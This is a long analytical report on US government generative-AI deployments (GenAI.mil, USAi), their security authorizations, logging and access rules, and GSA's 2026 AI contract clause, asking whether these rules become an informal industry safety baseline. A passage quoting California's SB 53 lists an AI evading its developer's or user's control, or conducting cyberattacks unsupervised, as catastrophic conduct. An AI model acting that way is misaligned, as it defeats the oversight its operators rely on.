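# Government chatbot deployments as informal safety baselines for AI vendors

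## Government chatbots and the idea of a safety baseline

A government deployment of generative AI is a chatbot or similar service that a government runs or buys for its own staff rather than for the public. In the United States, the Defense Department offers its workforce a platform called GenAI.mil, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs shared services for federal agencies, offers one called USAi. Both give staff access to models from companies that also sell to businesses and consumers. A company that has worked hard to meet the requirements of such a large, security-minded customer might start to treat them as the normal minimum for all customers, and other buyers might do the same. The requirements would then serve as an informal safety baseline, even if nobody designed them for that purpose and even if they ignore the worst things an AI model could do.

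### GenAI.mil and USAi

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. The War Department (2025) credited the launch to its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit of the department's research and engineering office. That office and the Chief Digital and AI Office are now expanding the platform together. Google was the only supplier at first, with Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, from OpenAI, and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's xAI, which has merged with SpaceX. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* describes the typical work as unclassified, document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration. Anthropic's Claude was originally planned too, but a dispute over contractual limits on its use kept it off the platform.

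Officials have given user counts for GenAI.mil that are hard to reconcile. On the day it added Grok, the Department of War reported that more than 1.7 million of its 3 million-plus personnel had used the platform at least once. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, repeated the 1.7 million figure on 22 September and said about half a million were "power users" who turned to generative AI nearly every day. But in June, DefenseScoop (2026) had quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that one and a half million people were using AI "every day". On 24 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a still higher figure from a top official. Mazol's total matched one from three weeks earlier, so the platform may have grown since that count.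 On the more cautious numbers, over half the department has tried GenAI.mil and about one person in six relies on it. Before the launch, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI.

USAi is smaller and began more as a place to test models. GSA opened it on 14 August 2025 (PYMNTS, *Washington Opens AI Sandbox for Federal Agencies*) and charged agencies nothing. Staff could chat, generate code and summarise documents with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A GSA official told FedScoop that the agency would be a "curator of sorts" in choosing the models. In its launch announcement, GSA stressed that agencies could try models on USAi before deciding what to buy.

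The published figures for USAi count agencies, not people. Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said in June 2026 that more than 25 agencies were using it, and MeriTalk reported that he planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) cites MeriTalk for the same speech but gives 16, probably because someone confused "sixty" and "sixteen." *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports from the agency's website that the free period ended around the start of September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of usage. GSA is now trying to move agencies from small pilots to everyday use, which makes USAi more like GenAI.mil.

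### Authorization, FedRAMP and impact levels

Before a federal agency puts an information system into use, a senior official has to decide that its security is acceptable and grant an authorization, or "authority to operate". The official reviews the system's security controls (who can log in, how it encrypts data, what it records, what staff do after a break-in), the evidence that those controls work, and the known weaknesses. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The process often takes months. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, has made avoiding that delay his main selling point for USAi. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026), he describes GSA as doing the "boring work" so that agencies can "just rapidly turn the key".

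The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) exists to stop agencies from repeating each other's security reviews of the same cloud service. The vendor assembles its security evidence once, the programme reviews it, and any agency can then use the result in making its own authorization decision. FedRAMP sorts services into low, moderate and high according to how much harm a security failure would do. In 2025 it introduced a faster process, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence.

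The Defense Department also has its own scale, the impact level, for how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. Levels run from 2, for information that can be made public, to 6, for information classified up to secret. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but which the government must still protect, such as many personnel and contracting records. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all hold level 5 on GenAI.mil. At the launch, the War Department told staff that this certification made the tools "secure for operational use". The level applies to the data and the environment that holds it, so two models with very different abilities could run in the same environment and earn the same level.

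### Three meanings of "safe enough"

When someone calls a chatbot safe enough for government, they may have any of three decisions in mind, and different people make each one.

In August 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts whose main terms it has already negotiated (GSA, 2025). A listing means that agencies may buy the chatbot through the schedule, but it establishes little else.

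A customer's own security reviewers may have accepted a chatbot, though their approval can take much longer than a catalogue listing. GovCIO's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* quotes a supporter of USAi who complained that agency chief information officers were "dragging their feet" over even the government version of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and liked the idea of bypassing them.

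The vendor may instead have judged the model fit for release based on its own tests, which need not involve a government customer. Leading developers run these tests partly under a frontier safety framework, a company policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger.

For ChatGPT, these decisions took place over almost four years. OpenAI released it to the public in late 2022, and GSA cleared it for sale to agencies in August 2025. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a custom version for the Pentagon on 9 February 2026. Staff could not use that version until 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) calls "months of security testing". So for over half a year, OpenAI's managers considered ChatGPT fit for the public and agencies could lawfully buy it, but the Pentagon had not yet approved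 it for GenAI.mil. The reviewers had not rejected it, and some of the delay may have gone into building the custom version. When access opened, Pentagon users got GPT-5.4 Terra, while OpenAI described the newer GPT-5.6 Terra as coming soon.

Absence from a government platform is weak evidence of a failed review. Claude is still missing from GenAI.mil because of the contract dispute, but on 27 October 2026 GSA expanded its own deal for Claude, with a 40% discount on usage for federal agencies (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

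### What makes a baseline informal

An informal baseline is a set of requirements that vendors or buyers treat as the normal minimum even though no law imposes it on them. It differs from related concepts in why people comply.

A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and a public authority can punish those who break it. A contract term binds only those who sign. For example, GSA issued a new AI clause for new contracts ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), but a company that sells nothing through GSA can ignore the clause unless one of its customers passes the terms along. A technical standard is a published description of how to do something, such as the catalogue of security controls from the standards institute NIST that FedRAMP draws on, and is not binding by itself.

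The same text can serve several of these roles. Suppose a private bank asks its chatbot supplier for the Pentagon's level 5 grade because the bank's security staff recognise it and have no better test. The supplier already has to meet those requirements to serve the Pentagon, but for the bank they are an informal baseline, because falling short would lose the supplier the sale and carry no other penalty.

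An informal baseline has no official text, so the evidence for one has to come from behaviour: what buyers put in their questionnaires, which features vendors build for all customers, and which questions people stop asking once they see a government approval. Marketing is a poor guide. When Google was chosen as the first vendor on GenAI.mil, Google Cloud (2025) quoted Karen Dahut, head of its public sector business, as saying the department was "setting a new standard". But in the same announcement Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said staff would get "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day", which, if anything, describes a product that moved from business to government.

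### Operational and catastrophic risk

Operational risk is the risk of harm from running a system badly, such as leaked data, wrong outputs, outages, lost records, or misuse by staff. Examples include a clerk pasting personnel files into an unapproved chatbot and a contracting officer relying on a regulation that a model invented. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or comparable damage, through misuse or its own actions.

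California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, puts numbers on the second idea. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of several kinds of conduct:

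- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A case must meet both parts of the definition. If a chatbot helps a group make a nerve agent that kills 60 people, the case qualifies, provided the help went materially beyond what the group could have found in public sources. The definition excludes a case in which an administrator misconfigures a chatbot's storage and exposes the records of two million employees, however expensive the clean-up, because the model did none of the listed things. SB 53 also exempts lawful activity of the federal government. Anyone asking whether government rules cover catastrophic risk should use the thresholds without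 that exemption, because it would exclude some of the activity they are asking about.

The two kinds of risk can share a cause. Good access control prevents embarrassing leaks and may also stop an intruder from using an AI agent for sabotage. The word "high" adds some confusion. Under the federal standard for categorising information systems, a system rates "high" when a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect on an organisation's operations, its assets or individuals. A service can therefore hold a FedRAMP High authorization, which indicates strong protection for its data and functions, without anyone having tested whether its model can help make a weapon.

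### The argument in four premises

The worry that government chatbots will set too low a bar for the whole market rests on four premises:

1. The deployments impose definite rules on logging, access and the way staff use the tools.
2. Those rules reach products that the vendors sell to other customers.
3. Vendors and buyers then treat meeting the rules as enough.
4. The rules leave catastrophic risk out.

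The argument that government chatbot rules lower safety standards elsewhere depends on three conditions: the rules spread beyond government, buyers treat them as sufficient, and they do not cover catastrophic risk. If the rules stayed inside government, they would not lower anyone else's standards. If buyers treated them only as a starting point, their spread would do little harm, and if they covered catastrophic risk, it would be welcome.

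Showing that the deployments impose definite rules would require written obligations that specify what a vendor must record and for how long, who may see the records, and which uses need a human's approval. Palmer's remark to his webinar audience that GSA is "standardizing telemetry", meaning the usage data that systems report, is some evidence of such rules. The premise would be weaker if the platforms added little to the commercial product. FedTech (2025) describes USAi as a "frictionless" way to explore AI tools, and *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) quotes an email in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to start using GenAI.mil immediately. Both show officials pushing hard for adoption, though neither rules out strict controls.

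Timing helps show whether government safety rules spread to commercial products. If a vendor builds a control for the government and later gives it to companies, that supports the idea of a government baseline, especially if the vendor cites the government requirement as the reason. If companies had the control first, the influence ran the other way. Separate government editions also count against the idea, because their protections may not apply to other editions. All three products on GenAI.mil are separate editions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that OpenAI, for instance, keeps data from ChatGPT Mil inside the military environment and does not train its models on it.

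The claim that people treat the rules as enough is the hardest to establish. A vendor that advertises its FedRAMP status shows only that the status helps sales, since it may still test its models for dangerous capabilities that FedRAMP reviews don't cover. The evidence would be stronger if a vendor dropped those tests and cited a government authorization instead, or if buyers stopped asking their own safety questions about authorized products. Vendors that keep following frontier safety frameworks stricter than their government contracts require would be evidence against the claim.

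The last premise depends mostly on what the rules require. It holds if they cover only data, access, records and output quality. It fails if a vendor must test its model for weapons-related or autonomous capabilities before the model can join a platform, or if the results of such tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, determine which models staff may use. Records law could also weaken the premise somewhat, because someone checking the logs for this kind of misuse could find an employee who was trying to get help with a pathogen.

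## Logging, access and workflow rules inside the deployments

USAi and GenAI.mil both have written rules about who may log in, what staff may type and what happens to the text afterwards. GSA has published much more detail than the Pentagon, so USAi is the better example of how such rules work.

### One request through USAi

A GSA employee signs in through the agency's identity service, which requires a password and a second proof of identity. The service passes the employee's name, work email, username, organisation and role to USAi. New users must first accept rules of behaviour and complete an orientation, according to GSA's privacy assessment of the system (2026). Staff at other agencies use their own agency's login. Employees of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) sign in with their usual credentials, and the agency's login system sends USAi a name, an email address and a user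 ID, according to FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) USAi* (2026).

Next, the employee picks a model or accepts the default. Amazon and Microsoft had joined the four original suppliers by September 2025 (FedScoop, *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*, 2025). Staff can also send one prompt to several models and compare the answers. The developers built in safety measures, including guardrails and system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's text (GSA, *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*).

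The prompt then goes to a model running on FedRAMP-authorized cloud infrastructure. FHFA says the authorization is at the moderate level and that data is encrypted in transit and in storage, with Amazon Web Services managing the storage keys. According to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the companies that supply the models cannot see prompts, responses or uploaded documents. This is possible because the developer gives the trained model to a cloud host, which runs it on computers the developer does not control and returns the answer to USAi without routing it through the developer's systems.

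GSA's June 2026 privacy assessment is hard to reconcile with that promise, because in it GSA lists "AI service providers" among the recipients of prompts and responses, under contracts that forbid training on government data. The phrase could mean the cloud hosts, but GSA also names "AI model providers" as the parties that process requests. For Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which both make models and run clouds, the two roles may overlap. Perhaps a technical barrier protects some prompts from the vendor and only a contract protects others.

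USAi logs the prompt, the response, the text of the uploaded report, any web searches the chatbot makes, and the employee's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It also logs the time, IP address, location, browser and what the employee clicked. GSA staff cannot opt out of the audit log.

Access to the log depends on a person's job:

- Employees see their own prompts, uploads and responses.
- Technical support staff see troubleshooting logs and limited parts of conversations, and only when an incident calls for it.
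- Security staff see audit logs and security events.
- At other agencies, that agency's own administrator can open its staff's conversations, and may use them for audits or pass them to an inspector general.

GSA's central team does not manage other agencies' conversations. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026) that his team works with data on which agencies adopt which tools, how many people use them, what they use them for, and how the tools affect their work.

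GSA keeps its employees' raw prompts and responses for 30 days and then deletes or sanitises them. It also keeps a redacted version for analysis and product improvement, with no stated time limit. Other agencies' logs are deleted automatically after a "limited period". FHFA's agreement required GSA to delete the agency's raw logs and accounts within 30 days of the trial's end, or by July 2026 at the latest. Thirty days is enough to investigate a promptly reported incident, but it is short for catching an employee who gradually misuses the tool over several months, unless the agency exports its logs.

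GSA tells the employee to review the summary before using it in official work, but nobody at GSA checks it centrally. A committee must approve each new type of use. Any other program that calls USAi automatically or collects its raw conversations needs a separate privacy review.

### The same request on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has stricter physical requirements. Defence staff need a Common Access Card, the department's smart identity card, and a connection to its unclassified network (Olness, *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, 2026). The Marine Corps order *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) allows Marines to use the platform only on government equipment. Once on the platform, users choose Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok.

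The chatbot can also draw on the War Data Platform, the department's central store of logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data. It inherits the user's permissions there, so someone who isn't allowed to open a financial dataset can't use the chatbot to read it. But Olness warned that combining many unclassified records can reveal something classified, and that AI makes it much faster to combine them. Staff can also build their own assistants with a tool called Agent Designer, which can query the same data as part of a repeated task.

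The list of forbidden data has shrunk quickly. In January 2026 the Marine Corps order barred classified information, protected health information and all personally identifiable information. Olness repeated that list in August. But according to the Marine Corps' *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* page, the authorization of 29 November 2026 allows 36 categories of personal data, including Social Security numbers, biometrics, passport details and religious preference. Classified and protected health information are still barred. The permitted list now includes "medical information" but not medical records, a distinction that a supervisor writing about an injured Marine could find difficult to apply.

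The Pentagon has said much less in public about its logs. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reported that soon after the launch, service members asked who could see their prompts and how long the department would keep them. The Marine Corps order of the following month noted that chat histories persist, but didn't specify for how long or who could see them. OpenAI's promise not to train on the data settles one concern about the vendor, but it doesn't establish which officials can read a conversation.

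### The failure each rule is meant to prevent

Most of these rules address familiar problems in office computing.

| Rule | How it works | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Staff log in with their employer's account | Weak separate passwords, and accounts the employer does not control |
| Automatic account management | The employer's staff directory opens, changes and closes chatbot accounts | A former employee who can still log in |
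| Role-based access | A person's job determines what they can see or change | Colleagues or support staff reading chats without a reason |
| Usage analytics | Administrators see who uses which model and how much | Unnoticed misuse, runaway costs and tools nobody uses |
| Data separation | Each customer's data stays in its own environment | One agency, or the vendor, reading another agency's data |
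| No training on government data | The vendor may not use prompts to improve its models | Private text resurfacing in answers to other customers |
| Record-keeping | The agency preserves prompts and outputs that document public business | Missing evidence when a court, auditor or citizen asks for it |
| Limits on data types | Staff may not enter certain categories of information | Sensitive data reaching a system without suitable protection |
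| Staff training | Users learn the rules and the tool's weaknesses | Careless uploads and misplaced trust |
| Human review | A person checks an output and answers for it | Invented facts in official decisions |

Record-keeping requirements can conflict with deletion policies. An Army memo that ExecutiveGov summarised requires system owners to keep AI prompts and content that count as government records, so that the Army can answer freedom-of-information requests in time. USAi treats raw conversations as temporary and deletes them. The two approaches are compatible only if someone saves the important material elsewhere. FHFA does this by exporting finished work to its own network and keeping it there under its normal records schedule.

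Agencies differ so much in the types of data they allow that a private buyer has no single rule to copy. The health department gave all its divisions ChatGPT, but HHS (2025) barred personal data, controlled unclassified information and even internal discussion of pending decisions. NIPRGPT, an earlier Air Force chatbot, accepted controlled unclassified information but not personal or export-controlled data, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ*. The homeland security department's chatbot also accepted personal data and some law-enforcement material, according to the Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools*. These differences come from the protections around each system and how much risk each agency will accept.

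A government-wide notice from the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2026) prohibited staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems that are internet-enabled, connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connected to environments that do not meet the required protections. Read literally, the ban on internet-enabled systems would rule out entering controlled information into GenAI.mil, which can search the web. ISOO probably meant to prohibit all three kinds of system only when they lack the required protections. The notice later describes "one-way open" systems, which take in outside information but do not send the user's data back out, as common in regulated settings.

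Training has been uneven. When GenAI.mil launched, staff told DefenseScoop that they had received no formal training and little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data. One defence official complained that Gemini drew on stored web content by default and that ordinary users would not know to turn this off. By August 2026, Olness was saying that all users had to take training on data security and invented answers. FHFA stated on its privacy form that USAi users receive no privacy training specific to the system, though its staff take general privacy and security courses every year.

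Human review depends almost entirely on the user. The Marine Corps order makes each user accountable for anything they produce with the system. Olness advised staff to check the chatbot's citations against the original document, check its figures against the source data, and have a colleague review the analysis before anyone changes a technical standard. Neither platform's published rules describe a general technical check that stops someone from pasting an unread answer into a memo.

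### FedRAMP's priority list, and who copied whom

FedRAMP turned some of these features into a condition for faster treatment. Its priority scheme, which took effect on 18 August 2025, covers conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, FedRAMP (2025) requires a service to meet all five of these criteria:

1. It offers "enterprise-grade" features, including single sign-on, automatic account management through a standard called SCIM, role-based access control and real-time analytics.
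2. It guarantees data separation and protection, and any model information from training on a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer authorizes otherwise.
3. At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the government's Chief Information Officers Council specifically recommends it.
4. Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule.
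5. It can meet the requirements for a FedRAMP 20x authorization within two months of acceptance into the scheme.

The second criterion is looser than the usual promise of "no training on your data". A vendor could train a model on an agency's documents and still qualify, as long as that model stayed with the agency. None of the five criteria requires a test of what the model can do.

The first service on the list was ChatGPT Enterprise, and FedRAMP noted that it already had all the required features. Many of these features had been standard in corporate products for some time. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, it offered single sign-on, a usage dashboard and a commitment not to train on customers' data. It added SCIM in July 2024. Anthropic announced its Claude Enterprise plan that September with single sign-on and role-based permissions. FedRAMP published its criteria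 almost a year later, so the criteria can't have prompted these features.

Officials were fairly open about following the market. In July 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army had blocked NIPRGPT from its network that April because its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, was uncomfortable with the tool's security for personal data and sensitive contract data. He argued that commercial AI companies had already done a lot of work to improve their products' security and record-keeping. In *AI strategies and compliance plan*, Whitman (2025) said FedRAMP 20x was meant to give agencies safe access to the tools the private sector already used. He also expected USAi to become less relevant, calling it infrastructure "for the immediate term" in FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025) and predicting that the market would eventually solve the problem.

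The earlier history is more mixed. Researchers at NIST set out a formal model of role-based access control in 1992, and companies had built the idea into ordinary business software by the time FedRAMP required it. Government has also added requirements that did not come from corporate buyers, such as the level 5 environment, public-records duties and the rules for controlled information. These are hard to extend to private customers because they depend on laws and data categories that apply to government work.

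OpenAI wrote in its February announcement that joining efforts like GenAI.mil would "help shape the technical norms" for AI across government. For the features in FedRAMP's first criterion, the evidence suggests that the government copied corporate buyers. The government's endorsement could still make it harder for a smaller vendor to leave those features out.

### What GSA measures

GSA runs three evaluations before it adds a model to USAi. One tests safety (FedScoop gave hate speech as an example), and another tests how well the model answers questions. The third is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail. Grok was still under review when USAi opened.

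Once a model is available, agencies can compare it with others. The USAi console records performance, bias and what Whitman calls "safety telemetry", and lets agencies run standard sets of tests and export the results. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said the platform shows users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. GSA produces these scores using controls from NIST and commercial testing tools. In the 2025 plan, Whitman also described preparations for joint tests with NIST and the government's cybersecurity agency, a forerunner of the agreement with CAISI on USAi testing.

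Comparing models helps an agency choose between them but does not by itself set a minimum standard. The model with the lowest bias score could still be too biased for a particular job, and Shive said each agency has to decide what risk it will accept. He also said GSA cannot see the usage data from other agencies' copies of the platform. That protects their privacy but makes it harder for GSA to notice a model failing in the same way at several agencies.

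GSA has studied its own staff more closely. USAi grew out of an internal chatbot, GSA chat, which the agency launched in March 2025. GSA's *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools* combined the chatbot's logs from its first five weeks with a survey of 281 employees and six follow-up interviews. The logs showed that 3,959 people, about 35% of the workforce, had tried it. The median user sent six prompts, and only 2% of employees used it at least daily.

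The survey helped explain why. A third of respondents said inaccurate content kept them from using the chatbot more, and a third cited poor output quality. Just over half complained that it was not integrated into their work. Users also wanted clearer guidance on how they were allowed to use it. However, the survey overrepresented daily users, who made up 14% of respondents, seven times their share of the workforce. People who had never tried the chatbot were 65% of the workforce but only 26% of respondents. The complaints may therefore understate the chatbot's lack of appeal to other staff.

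The evaluators were mainly studying adoption, but two figures from the logs are relevant to safety. First, 82% of users never switched from the default model. If USAi's users behave the same way, GSA's choice of default matters far more than the comparison tools. Second, only 16% of users rated a response. GSA's privacy assessment lists user feedback as one way to find inaccurate answers, so this safeguard may miss most of them.

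The evaluators recommended better integration, more training, consistent tracking of AI use and continued human oversight, but they did not test whether staff caught the chatbot's mistakes. An evaluation of human review would need to test this, for example by planting errors in summaries and counting how many reached a finished document.

### Singapore, the United Kingdom and Japan

Other governments adopted similar rules, in some cases earlier. Singapore's civil servants use Pair, an assistant built by a government software team called Open Government Products. When the team announced the project in early 2023, it had an agreement with Microsoft intended to prevent both Microsoft and OpenAI from seeing officials' data. USAi made its promise about model vendors two and a half years later. Like the Pentagon, Singapore also limits what data staff may enter based on its sensitivity.

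The UK has tried both a commercial product and its own tools. In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 civil servants tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The Government Digital Service said they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated 1,000 licences itself and found no robust evidence that such savings made the department more productive. Copilot works within the user's existing permissions, as does GenAI.mil's link to the War Data Platform. In its February 2025 AI guidance, the UK government also asks for "meaningful human control", which is close to the American rule on reviewing outputs.

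Japan's Digital Agency opened an in-house platform called Gennai to its staff in May 2025. About 950 people, roughly 80% of the agency, used it in the first three months. That is well above the 35% at GSA, though over a longer period and at an agency whose business is technology. Also in May 2025, the Japanese government issued guidelines that called for a chief AI officer in each ministry, a role American agencies also have, and set out checks for buying generative AI.

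All of these governments restrict sensitive data and hold staff responsible for how they use the chatbot's answers. Since large companies want much the same things, the similarity between the governments' rules is weak evidence that any one government set the standard.

Singapore and the UK have gone further in one respect by releasing tools that companies can use directly. Singapore's government technology agency published LionGuard, a filter that detects unsafe text in Singaporean English, and a foundation set up by another Singaporean agency released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) released Inspect, open-source software for evaluating models. Developers can use Inspect to test for dangerous capabilities, which FedRAMP's five criteria don't cover. But Inspect came from a body that studies advanced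 models, not from the people who run chatbots for civil servants.

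## The contract terms for selling language models to the US government

Most of the rules on USAi and GenAI.mil bind agencies and their staff. In October 2026 GSA began putting similar rules into its contracts with vendors, through clause 552.239-7001 of the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), its purchasing rulebook. The clause requires vendors to follow several of the platforms' practices, such as keeping audit trails and not training on government data. It also adds new duties, including reporting changes that weaken a model's guardrails.

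### From the first draft to a class deviation

GSA circulated the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, alongside a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule. The draft covered contracts for any kind of AI, not only language models. Vendors could use only AI systems whose components, like the systems themselves, were developed and produced in the United States. They had to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and follow a set of "unbiased AI principles". They had 30 days after winning a contract to disclose whether they had modified the system to comply with foreign or commercial rules. A company that resold another firm's model was responsible for that firm's compliance with the whole clause.

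After strong objections from industry, GSA published a second draft on 17 June that covered only data in language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several new protections for vendors. Vendors could keep trade secrets out of the documentation they handed over, and an agency had to give them written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence and the move from an American-only rule to risk-based checks on foreign ownership. GSA held a listening session in July and had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline.

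GSA released the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, an approved departure from an agency's purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explained in January how GSA's deviations work. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, may use the new text immediately and must use it in new solicitations from its effective date, which was 19 October for the AI clause. They may add it to existing contracts only in exchange for something of value ("appropriate consideration"). The deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it part of the regulation.

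GSA has promised formal rulemaking but has not given a date. It would have to publish a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and take public comments before adopting it. Until it adopts a rule, GSA can change or withdraw the clause much more easily than it could a regulation.

PSC wanted GSA to phase the clause in, but it took effect only three weeks after its release. Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms to the government, urged GSA to withdraw the rule completely, arguing that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA went ahead. A deviation formally applies only to GSA's own procurements, but in practice these include many purchases by other agencies. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the June version for its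 government-wide contracts, including the Multiple Award Schedule.

### Which products the clause covers

The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a "material feature", and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. These products include document and productivity tools with AI built in. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause as "self-deleting" because, even when it is in a contract, it has no effect if the contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems, or if the agency neither needs nor uses the product's AI features. A building contractor that plans its staff rotas with a chatbot would normally be exempt. A word processor with a small AI summary button is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the button counts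 as a material feature.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, had asked GSA to limit the clause to developers of language models and exempt service providers unless they built and ran custom systems for the government. GSA removed the June draft's separate definitions of developers, service providers, integrators and operators, but it kept ordinary commercial chatbots covered by the clause. If GSA had accepted BSA's proposal, the clause would have mattered much less for products that companies also buy.

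Where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those users accept by clicking a button. Palantir complained that GSA's terms were "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices in the commercial market", but GSA kept the override.

### Ownership, training and "government usage context"

Government data means what staff put into a model and what the model produces for them. Under the March draft, the government owned all of it, while the vendor kept its underlying model. The vendor could not use the data to train or improve models, or to guide its advertising, sales or business strategy. GSA's final clause kept government ownership and the training ban. The clause also let cloud hosts and firms providing support, security or maintenance see government data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

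When a contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete the government's data and anything it custom-built for the government, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that this explicitly includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". Fine-tuned weights are the numbers inside a model after extra training on an agency's material, and embeddings are numerical versions of its documents that help a chatbot search them. Deleting only the uploaded files would leave traces of their content in the weights and embeddings. FedRAMP's priority criteria included no deletion rule like this.

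The vendor keeps ownership of the "background data" it brought to the contract. In the final clause, GSA widened the definition of this data to include knowledge bases and reference materials that existed before the contract or that the vendor developed independently. If a legal publisher sells an agency a chatbot that answers from the publisher's case summaries, the agency owns the answers and the publisher still owns the summaries. The wider definition partly addresses the concerns of BSA, which had wanted GSA to leave knowledge bases out of the clause altogether.

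Usage records are harder to classify. Suppose a vendor stores no prompts from a financial regulator but counts how many arrive each hour. A sudden jump over a weekend could suggest that the regulator is about to act against a bank. In March, GSA had excluded technical data such as token counts (a measure of how much text a model processes) from government data, provided they contained no "government usage context", a phrase it did not define.

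The final definition covers records that exist because the government used the model under the contract. The records must also reveal how the government works, or reasonably support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Records can meet this test as a group even if no single record does, so the regulator's hourly counts would probably qualify.

The definition closely follows a proposal that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, made at the July listening session. She told FedScoop that it helped clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and making a product work worse (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Vendors use the same kinds of records for billing and repairs, so they will have to work out which ones they can still use freely.

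### Records, notices and tests

For systems that work in several steps, the vendor must provide a summary of what happened between the prompt and the answer. The summary covers intermediate actions, the choice of model, retrieved sources, and access by human reviewers. Agencies must be able to get it through a documented API, so that their own software can collect the records. GSA acknowledges in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It could show an auditor that an agent searched three databases before recommending a supplier, but not necessarily why it recommended that one.

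The stricter March draft required vendors to explain the reason for each choice of model, provide links and excerpts for every source, restrict human review of government data, and log any access. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that many contractors could neither stop an AI company from reviewing content nor force it to disclose so many intermediate steps. GSA now requires the summary only for functions that the system already performs and records. If a required capability does not exist when the contract begins, the vendor may offer an interim method and make its best efforts to develop the missing capability. This makes the duty easier to meet, but a vendor whose system keeps poor records also has less to report.

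The clause sets several deadlines for telling the government about problems and changes:

| Event | What the vendor must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A material violation of the clause | Notify the contracting officer | Within 72 hours |
| A material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes answers worse | Describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and the harms it found | Within 7 calendar days of identifying the change |
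| Replacement of a model with a major new version | Make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one | At least 30 calendar days before the switch |
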